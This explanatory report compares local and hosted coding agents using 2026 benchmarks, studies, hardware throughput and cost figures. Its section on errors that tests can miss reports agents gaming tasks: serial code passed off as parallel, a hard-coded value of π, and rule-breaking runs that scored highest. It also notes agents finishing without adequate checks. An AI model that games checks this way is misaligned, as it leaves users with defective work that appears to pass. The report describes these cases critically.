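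When two set-ups run on the same tasks, it is better to compare them by counting the tasks that only one of them solves. Suppose that, out of 64 tasks, one quantization solves nine that another misses and misses three that the other solves. If the two were equally good, chance would still split those 12 tasks at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the gap of six tasks, or 9 points, could be due to chance.

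### Testing one's own deployment

Published scores usually come from a different set-up than a local user's. Artificial Analysis, for example, normally tests models through providers' servers, while a local user may run four-bit weights with a short context. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes a four-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B that passed 38 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks (about 43%) in one run, using llama.cpp and the harness Pi. Alibaba reports 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.1 with the harness Terminus. The benchmark version, harness and precision all differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but the lower figure is a better forecast for someone running a similar four-bit set-up.

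The best tasks for a private test are closed issues from the team's own projects, preferably ones fixed after the model's release, so that the fixes can't have been in its training data. For each issue, the tester restores the code to its state before the fix and sets aside the tests that were added with the fix. Those tests should fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. If they don't, the task is broken and the tester should discard it. The tester also needs to delete the later history from the agent's copy of the repository so the agent can't find the fix with a single `git` command.

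Every run should use the same set-up the team will use in daily work. That means the same weights file, KV cache precision, inference server and harness versions, chat template, parser, context limit and reasoning effort. The tester should record all these settings with the scores.

Time limits need care on slow hardware because they also limit how many tokens a model can generate. In eight hours, a DGX Spark generating 15 tokens per second writes at most 432,000 tokens, while Artificial Analysis' hosted copy of Qwen3.8-27B, at 64 tokens per second, could write 1.8 million. The Terminal-Bench developers chose their limit by running tasks with far more time and memory than they expected agents to need, then looking for a setting that no longer affected scores. A local tester can do the same on a few tasks. A team that would never wait eight hours for a repair can set a shorter limit and report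 how many runs reached it.

Three runs per task are enough to show whether the agent is consistent. For 64 tasks, the 192 runs would take Qwen3.8-27B 80 hours on an RTX 5090, at the earlier estimate of 25 minutes per task, or 16 days on a DGX Spark, at two hours per task. A team with one machine might start with 20 tasks, which is enough to expose a broken parser or an unworkable context limit but not to choose between two similar models.

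For each run, the tester should save the final patch, the full log, the elapsed time, the input and output token counts, the number of invalid tool calls and the reason the run ended. Dividing the total time for all runs, including failed ones, by the number of solved tasks gives the average time per working repair. An agent that solves slightly fewer tasks in half the time may be more useful to someone waiting for the result.

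Finally, someone who knows the project should read the patches that passed, ideally without knowing which set-up produced them. Hidden tests can't detect every bad repair. An agent might fix the date import by switching every importer to day-first dates, including an untested one that reads American files. The reviewer can use FrontierCode's criteria, which include whether the change stays within the scope of the request, follows the project's style and risks breaking other features. The reviewer can then sort the patches into those the team would merge as they are, those that need small corrections and those that would take longer to repair than to rewrite.

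A team running a private evaluation can also use Terminal-Bench's rule for version numbers when something changes later. A new model file, harness version or task description requires new runs. If the team has only corrected a hidden test, it can grade the saved patches again.

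## What local agents completed in controlled studies

Public benchmarks mostly test repairs to well-known software projects. In 2026 several research groups gave local models other tasks, such as writing the controller for a water tank or cleaning survey data, and checked the results without relying on the agents' reports.

Most of these studies are small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of a harness and an open-weight model 52 times under fixed settings. They found that repeated runs of one pairing differed more than the pairings differed from each other, and they estimate that telling the harnesses apart would take tens to more than a hundred runs of each. The studies below ran each condition between one and five times per task, so only their larger differences deserve much weight.

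### Firmware, with and without outside tests

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) tested whether agents could write firmware, the software that runs inside a device and controls it, from a plain description of what the device should do. Each of the five tasks was to write a controller for a simulated industrial process. The simplest controller has to turn a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. It has to leave the pump as it was between those levels, and switch it off if the sensor sends nothing for more than a second. The hardest controller has to filter water, let it settle and then drain it, starting again if a disturbance interrupts the last two stages.

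The researchers ran five Qwen3.5 models on one RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, using llama.cpp with four-bit weights and reasoning turned off. They reached two hosted models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, through GitHub Copilot. All seven models used the Pi harness and had up to an hour per run, and their code ran on a simulated microcontroller. A run passed only if its code passed every hidden test, including tests of how the simulated process behaved.

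Each model attempted every task three times under four conditions, 420 runs in all. The table gives the number of passes out of 15.

| Model | One submission, no testing tools | One submission, own tests | Resubmission after pass or fail | Resubmission after detailed test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
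| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

When agents relied on their own tests, the condition closest to ordinary use, Qwen3.5-27B passed about as often as GPT-5.4-mini but used 6.9 million tokens per run, compared with 1.0 million for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3.5-27B passed the two easiest tasks every time but never passed the water-filtering task, which GPT-5.4 passed in two of three runs.

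Being able to build, run and test the firmware hardly helped. The seven models together passed 39 times with those tools and 37 times without them. Results from the hidden tests seem to have helped more, but agents that received them could also submit more than once, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Agents often write incomplete tests. An agent might test the levels at which the pump switches but not the band between them, see every test pass, and submit a faulty controller.

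Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest gain, from 4 passes to 10. It may be poor at finding faults but able to repair them once they are found. However, with 15 runs per condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 45 percentage points, so even this 40-point rise is uncertain.

The same model averaged 17 minutes per run across all four conditions, compared with 26 minutes for the dense 27B model, but it passed 26 of 60 runs while the 27B model passed 38. Including time spent on failed runs, the two took about the same time per working controller (39 and 41 minutes), but users have more failures to catch with the faster model.

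### Survey data and the wording of the task

Researchers who work with personal data often aren't allowed to send it to an outside service, so a local agent may be the only kind they can use. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had agents prepare data from Next Steps, which has followed people in England from age 14 to 32. The agents wrote scripts in R, a language for statistics, to combine answers from several survey rounds. The 20 tasks called for 102 variables, such as sex, income and housing tenure.

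A program compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while numerical variables had to match almost exactly. A task counted as complete only if all its variables were correct.

The team ran eight open-weight models three times per task in SmolAgents, a small harness from Hugging Face, on University College London's own computing facility. It did not test a hosted model. Quantized versions of the larger models fit on a 24 GB card, but the paper does not report their scores separately.

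The table shows the share of tasks completed. A detailed prompt explained the logic for each variable, while a brief prompt listed only the variables and categories wanted.

| Model | Detailed prompt | Brief prompt | Detailed, ignoring missing values | Brief, ignoring missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 48.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.3% | 50.0% | 78.3% | 56.7% |
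| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.7% | 43.3% | 88.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.3% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 41.7% |

The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, completed nothing because it could not reliably produce the reply format that the harness required.

A clear specification raised Gemma 4 31B's score by 27 points compared with a brief prompt. Surveys distinguish several kinds of missing answer, such as a refusal and a question that did not apply, and a brief prompt leaves the agent to guess how to record them. When the researchers ignored missing values, Gemma's score rose under both prompts but the gap between them stayed about the same, so missing values explain many of the errors but not the effect of the prompt.

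Some tasks remained hard even with full instructions. Every model prepared the language and region variables correctly in every run, but none prepared the housing tenure variable correctly in any of its 21 attempts. Nixon and colleagues point out that measures such as body mass index have nearly universal definitions that will have appeared often in a model's training data, while housing categories are specific to one survey.

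Tasks with longer prompts had lower completion rates (a correlation of −0.75), as did those that needed longer scripts (−0.64) or more kinds of operation (−0.60). With only 20 tasks, these factors are hard to separate. Long prompts consisted mostly of descriptions of survey variables, so prompt length partly reflects how much unfamiliar detail the model had to process.

### Unfamiliar libraries

Home-automation programs are short, but they must follow the rules of the system that runs them. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) studied Wactorz, an open-source system that uses language models to interpret requests, control devices, plan automations and write Python programs. They ran seven local models at four-bit precision with llama.cpp on a DGX Spark and compared them with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

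The best all-round local model was Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters. In four of the five steps tested, it did not differ significantly from either hosted model, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5, though it did worse than Sonnet 5 on device control by a nearly significant margin. The exception was writing programs, where Sonnet 5 succeeded on all 50, Haiku 4.5 on 47 and Gemma on 40.

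| What the program mainly does | Programs | Gemma 4 26B | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to messages, checks at intervals, averages recent readings or cleans up on exit | 17 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Asks a language model for an answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Handles a requested task or a set data format | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Publishes data, stores values, reads one message or does other simpler work | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

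Programs in the first row depend on callbacks and the program's lifecycle. A callback is a function that a program gives the system to run later, such as whenever a door sensor sends a message. In Wactorz, a callback takes exactly one argument. The system also runs each program's main function repeatedly, so that function must not contain an endless loop. The prompt included these rules, with correct and incorrect examples.

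Kasnesis and colleagues attribute almost all of Gemma's deficit to callbacks and lifecycle, but this group accounts for only six of its ten failures. The evidence is also indirect, because the grader they describe checked that a program compiled and defined the required functions but didn't run it. A callback with the wrong number of arguments could pass that check.

The system was then tested on 46 requests in a real installation, where one person judged whether the right thing had happened. It succeeded on 40 with hosted models throughout, 39 with a hosted model used only for planning and writing programs, and 36 with local models alone. The mixed arrangement cost 28% as much in hosted-model fees as the fully hosted one. The judge knew which arrangement was running, and the test covered only one installation.

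In two of the live failures, programs that counted recent readings always got zero. The researchers at one point say this confirms the local models' weakness, but they also trace it to a bug in Wactorz that made correct code fail. A developer investigating such a failure has to check the library as well as the model.

Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared libraries more directly in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* They asked agents to write seven mathematical routines in C++ that divide their work among a processor's cores. The agents wrote each routine with four libraries, from OpenMP, which has many public examples, to the much newer TTG, which has few. They also wrote an ordinary single-core version of each routine.

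Five local models worked in OpenCode for up to two hours per program. The models ran in llama.cpp on a machine with four 32 GB V100 cards, although the four-bit weights of Qwen3.8-27B would fit on one. The researchers tested all 175 programs on new data with 1 to 64 threads. Qwen3.8-27B got 30 of its 35 programs right, and Ornith-1.5-35B got 29. Qwen3.6-35B also got 29 right, but seven of its supposedly parallel programs ran serially. The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano produced six correct programs, and its 4-billion-parameter version produced none.

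The three stronger models succeeded on 17 of 21 programs with OpenMP, 17 with HPX, 16 with StarPU and 11 with TTG. They solved all 12 parallel versions of the simplest vector routine but only 4 of 12 for Cholesky factorization, a matrix method whose steps depend on one another. Success rates varied more between algorithms than between libraries, so the figures do not really support Bantel and colleagues' conclusion that familiarity with the library matters more than the difficulty of the algorithm.

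Of the 108 programs that agents compiled at least once, 90 passed, compared with 5 of the 67 that they never compiled. This doesn't prove that compiling caused the difference, because most of the uncompiled programs came from the two Nemotron models, which were weak in other ways too.

Qwen3.8-27B's fastest matrix multiplication took 0.159 seconds, compared with 0.176 for OpenBLAS, an established library for such work. But the model spent 49 hours on its 35 programs and reached the two-hour limit in 17 sessions, often after it had a correct version. A harness that ended each session once an outside test passed could have saved much of that time.

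### Local models working for a hosted one

In the delegation studies from *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 read a project, described a task to a local model and reviewed the code the local model returned. Hidden tests then checked the project.

One study tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at about three bits per weight, as a local worker on five small TypeScript jobs. Claude working alone passed all 15 trials. When Claude delegated to the local model, 26 of 30 trials passed and kept the local model's code, although Claude may have edited it.

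Another study tested two local models on 15 small artificial projects under stricter rules. The models were four-bit versions of Nemotron Cascade 2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, both running on a laptop with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory. Each model worked on every project in three separate runs. In each run, it had one attempt of at most two minutes and 4,096 tokens. It had to return a single piece of valid JSON without changing the parameters of existing functions, and Claude had to approve the code.

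| Outcome | Nemotron Cascade 2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude accepted the code and it passed | 11 | 0 |
| Passed after Claude rewrote part of the code | 1 | 0 |
| Changed a function's parameters | 13 | 26 |
| Invalid JSON | 4 | 13 |
| Claude rejected the code | 8 | 5 |
| Time limit, cancellation or interruption | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

Many rejections had little to do with whether the code worked. In 36 of them, the worker's only change to the parameters was dropping a leading underscore from a name, which made no difference to ordinary callers. The developer later ran that code unchanged, and 19 of the 36 passed the hidden tests. Without the naming rule, at most 18 of Nemotron's 45 attempts and 12 of Qwen's could have succeeded, and Claude might still have rejected some of those.

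The contract therefore made the local models look worse than they were, but it doesn't explain the whole drop from 26 in 30. The tasks, serving software and precision also changed. Nemotron's 12 passes came from only five of the 15 projects, so the choice of projects mattered too.

Working alone, Claude passed 45 of 45 in the stricter study. At list prices, its tokens cost about $0.15 per success, compared with $1.31 when it delegated to Nemotron. In the earlier study, delegating cost around 50% more than working alone. Writing the instructions and reviewing the result took more of Claude's tokens than the local model saved.

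These results rest on private records that outsiders cannot check. AI tools helped write the tasks and tests, and the developer is building a related commercial system. The reported counts include replacements for 16 sessions that a subscription limit prevented from starting. Counting those sessions as failures would lower Claude's total to 37 and Nemotron's accepted successes to 8.

### Small machines and model size

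A 6 GB laptop card can hold a 7-billion-parameter model at four bits. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one such card, an RTX 4050, using 30 textbook problems such as ordering tasks by their dependencies. Each answer was a short piece of Python code, graded with fixed tests.

The model solved 73% of problems in one attempt and 83% when it could see its error and retry up to twice. When the same model planned, wrote, reviewed, optimized and explained the code in separate roles, it solved 77% and took 113 seconds per problem, compared with 13 for simple retries. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, so the extra roles added a lot of time without a clear benefit.

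The model did much worse on problems from public collections. It solved 55% of 64 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 6% of 50 introductory problems from APPS. The scores may understate the model's ability. In the retry condition on the textbook problems, 40% of the failures came from code that the test sandbox blocked, for example for importing a forbidden module.

Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much larger model, also ran on this laptop, with 13 GB of its weights in main memory. It solved nine of ten textbook problems in one attempt, at 73 seconds each. Someone with a small card who can wait a minute for a function may be better off with this model than with one that fits entirely on the card.

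The developer Lasn tested three sizes of Gemma 4, quantized to four bits, on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory. The 26B model wrote ten small JavaScript functions in 51 seconds with reasoning off, and all ten passed. With reasoning on, it took 14 minutes and only five passed. The smallest version, E4B, also did well on functions, but without reasoning it got only two of six regular expressions right. These are patterns for matching text, and one wrong character can break them.

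Within one family, size is a fairly good guide to performance. The dense Qwen3.5 models with 27, 9, 4 and 2 billion parameters passed 38, 14, 5 and 0 of 60 firmware runs. Despite its size, the smallest model averaged 55 million tokens per run, and it usually submitted nothing. Size is a much weaker guide across families. Nemotron 3 Nano and Ornith have similar total sizes but produced 6 and 29 correct programs in the study by Bantel and colleagues. GPT-OSS-20B completed more of the data-preparation tasks than the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but no more than Devstral Small 2, which uses nearly seven times as many parameters per token.

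None of the studies tested how the number of files affects success. Most used tasks that required a single file or function, and *Beyond Benchmarks* gives no separate result for its multi-file projects. Real repositories are probably harder. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a test by the Belgian research centre imec, the model that fits on one card solved about a third of 64 real coding tasks.

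### Errors that tests can miss

Many of the failures involved events that have to happen in the right order. One of Qwen3.8-27B's parallel programs should have specified which matrix blocks each step needed, but it specified the pointers to those blocks instead, so OpenMP could not keep the steps in order. The firmware agents had similar trouble with timeouts and sequences, as did Gemma with callbacks. Such code can look right and pass a short test because the fault appears only with certain timing or after a certain series of events.

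Agents also finished jobs without adequate checks, which accounted for 12.8% of failures in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of harnesses. In the survey study, Ministral 3 14B recorded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, the code for a question that did not apply. The script ran without a warning, so someone who checked only that it ran would have missed that the error reversed the sign of a result. In a simple comparison using the researchers' own data, people in paid work at 19 had incomes at 32 that were about £39 lower than others', but in Ministral's version they were about £11 higher.

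Agents sometimes chose the easiest design that would pass. Qwen3.6-35B wrote matrix routines that ran as one serial task inside a parallel library, and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B returned π as a fixed number instead of calculating it. Both gave correct output, and only reading the code revealed the shortcuts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that fewer than one run in twenty broke their task's rules about data, but those runs had the highest scores. A user who kept the best-scoring of several attempts would therefore tend to pick one that broke the rules. Rejecting rule-breaking runs before choosing the best gave reliably better results.

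Less capable models also invented library functions, which caused 10 of the 24 build failures in the parallel-programming study. The compiler reports this error immediately, so it is less serious than a plausible wrong action. When people asked for devices that a home did not have, Gemma 4 E2B still tried to operate something in 87% of cases. Across all the models, three quarters of the commands sent in response to such requests named a real device in the home, so a check for valid device names would not have blocked them.

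### Suitable work and human review

Local agents are best suited to jobs like the easier ones in these studies. A model of about 30 billion parameters has a good chance of writing a single script, a small function, a conversion with a standard definition or a controller with simple thresholds, especially if someone else has written tests for the difficult cases. Jobs that involve complicated event sequences, little-known libraries or unwritten local conventions need a stronger model or more supervision. Applying this to ordinary business software is an inference, because none of the studies tested large existing codebases.

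Nixon and colleagues recommend that people review all generated code, especially with smaller models, whose errors can be silent. They expect local models to be most useful for first drafts that a researcher corrects. Kasnesis and colleagues used a human judge because an automatic check could miss a program that starts normally and then does the wrong thing. García-Carrasco and colleagues regard their simulation as a step before tests on real hardware, where sensor noise and delays could expose further faults.

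None of these studies timed a human reviewer, so their results do not show how much work a local agent leaves for a skilled programmer or whether it saves them any time.

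## The gap between local and hosted models

In July 2026 imec gave the same 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks to three open-weight models and to Claude Opus 4.8, then one of the strongest hosted models. All four worked in Claude Code. imec ran the set about 100 times, varying the machines and the number of users, and averaged the resolution rates.

| Model | Hardware | Resolution rate | Sessions at a comfortable speed |
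|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 8-bit | one H200 | 37.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | four H200s | 41.9% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | eight B200s | 63.3% | 8 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's servers | 62.5% | not applicable |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only model that ran on a single accelerator, solved about 24 tasks, and Opus solved 40. That 25-point difference on the same tasks is too large to be due to chance. The five-point difference between Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, and GLM-5.2 effectively tied with Opus. An open-weight model could therefore match a leading hosted one on this test, but only on a machine with eight data-centre accelerators.

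Published scores give little sign that Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, favoured Opus. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists SWE-bench Pro leaderboard results of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 62.1% for GLM-5.2, so Opus did somewhat worse than usual in imec's sample. Qwen3.6 might still have done better in another harness.

### How many people one machine can serve

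imec added sessions until tasks took much longer than they did with Opus over the network. On one H200, Qwen3.6 handled 32 sessions easily, and with 48 a task took about twice as long as with Opus. On a DGX Spark, a single session already took almost three times as long, and more than one or two produced a stream of time-out errors.

The two machines have similar amounts of memory and can hold the same model, but the H200 generated at least 30 times as many tokens per second in total. Its memory bandwidth is only about 18 times as high. The rest of the difference probably comes from its greater arithmetic capacity, which lets it serve many sessions each time it reads the weights.

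A card that handles 32 sessions may serve more or fewer than 32 developers. The test sessions sent nothing to the model while they installed software and ran the final tests. Developers also pause to read and think, so the card might serve a larger team, but a developer who runs four agents at once uses four sessions. The limit also depends on the server's settings. Beyond about 48 to 64 sessions, output on the H200 machines collapsed instead of levelling off, which imec attributes to the size of the KV cache and to vLLM's default split of work between prefill and decode.

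GLM-5.2 offers higher quality but was slow even on eight B200s, which produced only about 175 tokens per second in total and were close to saturated at 16 sessions. With eight sessions, tasks already took three times as long as with Opus.

### What the same tasks cost

imec also worked out what it cost to run all 64 tasks once. For bought and rented machines, the cost is the hourly price multiplied by the time the whole set took, which was 28 minutes for Qwen3.6, 31 for DeepSeek and 101 for GLM-5.2.

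| Model | Developer's hosted service | Bought, always busy | Bought, busy 30% of the time | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.43 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $98 | not for sale | not for sale | not for sale |

The purchase figures spread the price of the hardware over five years and leave out electricity and maintenance. They are also calculated for a machine that, whenever it is busy, runs the most efficient number of simultaneous sessions. One developer with one agent runs far fewer, so a card on their desk costs far more per task than the table shows.

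Utilisation matters just as much. Teams use coding agents heavily in the morning and mid-afternoon and hardly at all at night, but the owner pays for the hardware around the clock. imec cites average utilisation of 15% to 22% for systems that serve a company's own developers, and says even well-run ones rarely exceed 25% to 35%. The 30% column is therefore fairly optimistic. At 20%, the H200 would cost $2.15 per set, more than renting one by the hour. Owning becomes cheaper than renting at about 27%, provided the team would switch off the rented card when nobody needs it. Scheduling automated jobs overnight is one way to reach that level.

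The break-even point against hosted services varies widely. The eight B200s have to be busy 15% of the time to undercut the hosted price of GLM-5.2, while the four H200s have to be busy 89% of the time to undercut DeepSeek's. Most of the difference comes from discounts on repeated input. Up to 98% of a coding agent's input tokens can come from a cache, and DeepSeek charges very little for these. Alibaba's price for Qwen3.6 included no such discount, so the apparent 35-fold saving from renting a card reflects Alibaba's pricing more than the economics of local models.

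Cost per task also doesn't account for failed tasks. At 30% utilisation, the H200 cost about 6 cents per solved task and Opus $2.45. But Opus solved 16 more of the 64 tasks for about $97 more, or roughly $6 each. A programmer repairing a failed attempt by hand will usually cost more than $6 within a few minutes. On these figures, a team that is free to use a hosted model has little financial reason to accept the lower success rate. imec likewise concludes that the better reasons for buying hardware are control over data and freedom from a provider's usage limits.

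### Scores in December 2026

All four of imec's models now have successors. The scores below all come from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which dates from late October and covers both local and hosted models.

| Model | Where it runs | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | hosted only | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | hosted only | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | hosted only | 58 |
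| GPT-6 Astra | hosted only | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open weights, several accelerators | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open weights, one accelerator | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | open weights, one accelerator | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open weights, one accelerator | 20 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B reportedly leads Inkling 2 Mini by five points, which would put it at about 25. That would make it the best of the single-accelerator models, but still about 40 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The highest score overall comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the scores for Gemini, Opus and DeepSeek come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis itself, gives that model 57. Artificial Analysis also announced the score for Inkling 2 Mini in a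 note of 20 November 2026.

Part of that gap has little to do with programming. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 15% of the index on 3,000 factual questions, which test how accurately a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. Small models have fewer parameters for storing facts, but a coding agent can often look them up in the project. The index is still more relevant to agents than a set of exam questions would be, because 60% of it consists of agent tasks in code repositories, terminals, business software and folders of documents.

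The gap looked much smaller on the previous generation of tests. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Qwen3.5-27B at 42 and the two leading hosted models at 57. The tests have since changed, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

Hosted models also differ widely in price. According to Tom's Hardware, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 13 times as much per index task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Many teams are therefore choosing between a local model and a cheap hosted one, so the best hosted score is the wrong comparison for them.

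### The gap widens on longer and harder work

How far local models trail hosted ones depends heavily on the task. The next table lists imec's result alongside benchmark scores from earlier sections. The last column is the local score divided by the hosted score.

| Work | Model for one accelerator | Hosted model | Local as share of hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one issue, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 63% | GPT-5, 70% | 90% |
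| Larger changes, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 37.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 62.5% | 59% |
| Changes a maintainer would accept, FrontierCode 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, 14.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46.9% | 32% |
| Long terminal jobs, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Qwen3.8-27B, 5.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 68.2% | 8% |

The first comparison probably understates the gap on single issues, because GPT-5 was already an old model when Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison. The last three rows compare models released closer together, and the figures still fall from 59% to 8%.

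A single model's scores vary similarly across benchmarks. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model imec tested, scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 51.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by Alibaba's own figures. The SWE-bench Verified score is about twice the success rate that imec found on SWE-bench Pro.

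The gap between a stronger and a weaker agent should widen as jobs get longer. If a job succeeds only when every step does, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a ten-step job 90% of the time, and one that gets 97% right finishes it 74% of the time. With 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 5%. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so a step counts as right here if it leaves no lasting error. Weaker models are probably also worse at repairing mistakes, which would widen the gap further.

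The benchmarks cannot establish that length itself is the cause. Long terminal tasks also require more specialized knowledge, such as how to configure a server or write a formal proof, so a small model might fail even a short version. Testing this would require tasks of different lengths built from equally difficult steps.

### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap as a time lag. If the best open-weight model today performs as well as the best hosted model did in July, the lag is the time since July. This lag describes past progress and does not predict when open-weight models will match today's hosted models.

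Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models of any size lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

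Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on that scale. That is higher than GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but lower than the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. By these three scores alone, Kimi K2.6 would have been at the frontier until Gemini 3 Pro's release, so it was about five months behind when it came out.

Epoch AI's main estimate uses a more lenient rule because every score on the index is uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of those samples. Comparing the central scores directly, as in the example, raises the average lag from four months to six.

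The gap averaged eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a lag of "four months" is a generous reading of the same data. Using a similar method, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag grew slightly if it changed at all.

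These figures describe the best open-weight models, which are mostly far too large for one accelerator. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion parameters.

#### One consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that models that fit on a single gaming card lag the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It assumed four-bit weights, which set a limit of about 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It drew one straight trend line through the best scores of models under the limit and another through the best scores of any model. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

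| Measure | Average lag, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing two answers | 12.4 months |

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest and was never a good guide to coding agents. Two of the four measures are sets of exam questions, and a third is based on users' votes on chat answers. The memory budget allowed only 8,000 tokens of context, less than a third of the length of the instructions Cline sends before adding any code. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

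The institute's 2026 data allow a rough update. The institute scored Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released on 25 February 2026, at 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025. Based on central scores, the Qwen model was at least ten months behind when it was released, near the upper end of the older range. The scores are uncertain enough that the two models could be equal, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable weights.

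Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* listed the same model at 144 and the best model at 173. This 29-point gap is more than three times the gap for open-weight models of any size. Alibaba has since released better models that fit on one card, so this comparison exaggerates how far behind a December user is.

#### Private benchmarks

Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the public cannot see, than on public ones. Epoch AI points to evidence of this and suggests that open-weight developers tune more aggressively for public tests. Its own index depends on public benchmark results, so it thinks four months is probably an underestimate. A second reason is that leading companies do not always release their strongest models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

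Serving errors, as well as tuning, could explain the pattern. To keep questions secret, the owner of a private test may avoid the model developer's own service and run the model on another company's server, where a wrong template or parser can lower the score. The pattern still matters to users, because a company's own repository resembles a private benchmark in that nobody has tuned a model for it.

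### Why the gap may matter little for daily work

Much programming consists of small, well-defined jobs whose results a programmer can check quickly. Someone who asks for a function, a test or a fix to a date import doesn't need an agent that can work alone for eight hours. If a local model can do these jobs, a better hosted model adds little, and new releases from competitors don't make the local model any worse at them.

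The lag supports this argument too. Even a model ten months behind matches the best hosted models of ten months earlier, which many programmers were already using every day. In August, Willison noted that Qwen3.8-27B was within one point of both GLM-5.2, which tied with Opus in imec's test, and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro on the version of the index used at the time.

Those two results together do not show that Qwen3.8-27B equals Opus 4.8 at repository work, because small models looked best on the version of the index then in use, and coding was only part of it. Better evidence comes from tests of bounded jobs, such as the single-issue repairs and home-automation steps on which local models came close to hosted ones.

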